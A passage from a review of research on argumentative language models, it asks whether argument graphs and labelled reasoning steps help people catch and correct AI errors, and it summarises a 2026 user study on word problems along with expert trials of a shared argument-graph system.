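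No participant had to decide whether QCancer was right, so the study doesn't measure error detection either. It does give a reason to test argument graphs against well-written text, because members of the public said they understood text better. Of these studies, only Graphionale compared graphs and text with the same content and also counted how often people caught the AI's mistakes.

### Whether people can correct the reasoning

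Contestability requires a person to notice an error, find the faulty argument, and change it in a way that improves the verdict. DF-QuAD guarantees which way a correction can move the claim's strength, but only an experiment with people can show whether their corrections tend to be right.

The main papers on argumentative language models report no experiment on whether argument graphs help people catch AI errors. Freedman and colleagues evaluate inference-time argumentation without users, measuring its accuracy and how consistently it scores and ranks arguments. In the case study of glioblastoma treatments, the researchers made the corrections themselves. Nowak and colleagues plan to test whether Glassbox's maps help people detect errors that the researchers have inserted, but this would not test whether users' edits improve the answer. Participants in the Graphionale experiment couldn't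 edit the graphs, and Wang and colleagues name editable graphs as a key direction for future work.

The closest experiment, in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026), let people correct an AI's reasoning, but did not present that reasoning as an argument graph. In it, 80 people checked the AI's solutions to four mathematical word problems, and two of the solutions were wrong. One group saw an ordinary chain of thought. The other saw separate steps with labels such as "goal" and "premise", and could click on a statement to highlight what it depended on. Anyone who found a mistake wrote a comment on that step, and the model redid the solution from there.

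| Measure | Labelled steps | Ordinary chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Recognised mistakes that the user's comment fixed | 36% | 60% |

People found the labelled steps significantly easier to use and more useful than ordinary text, but they were no better at judging or correcting the solutions, and may have done worse. Of the 37 people with labelled steps, 13 recognised any mistake, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary text, though this gap may be chance (p ≈ 0.06 by a simple test). The labelled solutions were also about three times as long, and the model generated them separately, so their mistakes may have been harder to spot than those in the ordinary text.

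In Schröppel's study, neither group scored above 68 percent on school-level mathematics, even with a bonus for doing well, and guessing would have given 50 percent. This matters for contestability because if people judged the arguments in an ArgLLM's graph about as well, many of their corrections would change a right verdict to a wrong one. Professionals working in their own field might do much better, but that also needs testing.

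*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a person and a language model work on the same argument graph, a map of claims, evidence, assumptions and objections drawn from a set of documents. The model can propose changes, but none takes effect until the person accepts it. Four experts from consulting, product development, law and immunology tried the system.

The study had four participants and no comparison group, so it can't show whether their conclusions improved. But it does identify a problem for systems that score arguments. The experts distinguished the role a piece of evidence plays in an argument from how much it should count, which depended on its authority, credibility, recency and context. In a QBAF, the edges record the role, but a single base score has to represent all the other factors. If an expert lowers that score for a medical guideline, the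 next user can't tell whether the expert thought the guideline was out of date or doubted its authors, and so doesn't know which objection to answer.

In the research agenda *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) favour systems that let people and AI revise an argument together, which they see as similar in spirit to evaluative AI. They list as open questions whether such teams make fewer errors than a person or an AI alone, and how easily people can find and correct mistakes. They also ask whether these systems would save any time, since inspecting and correcting an AI's arguments could take longer than doing the work without it.
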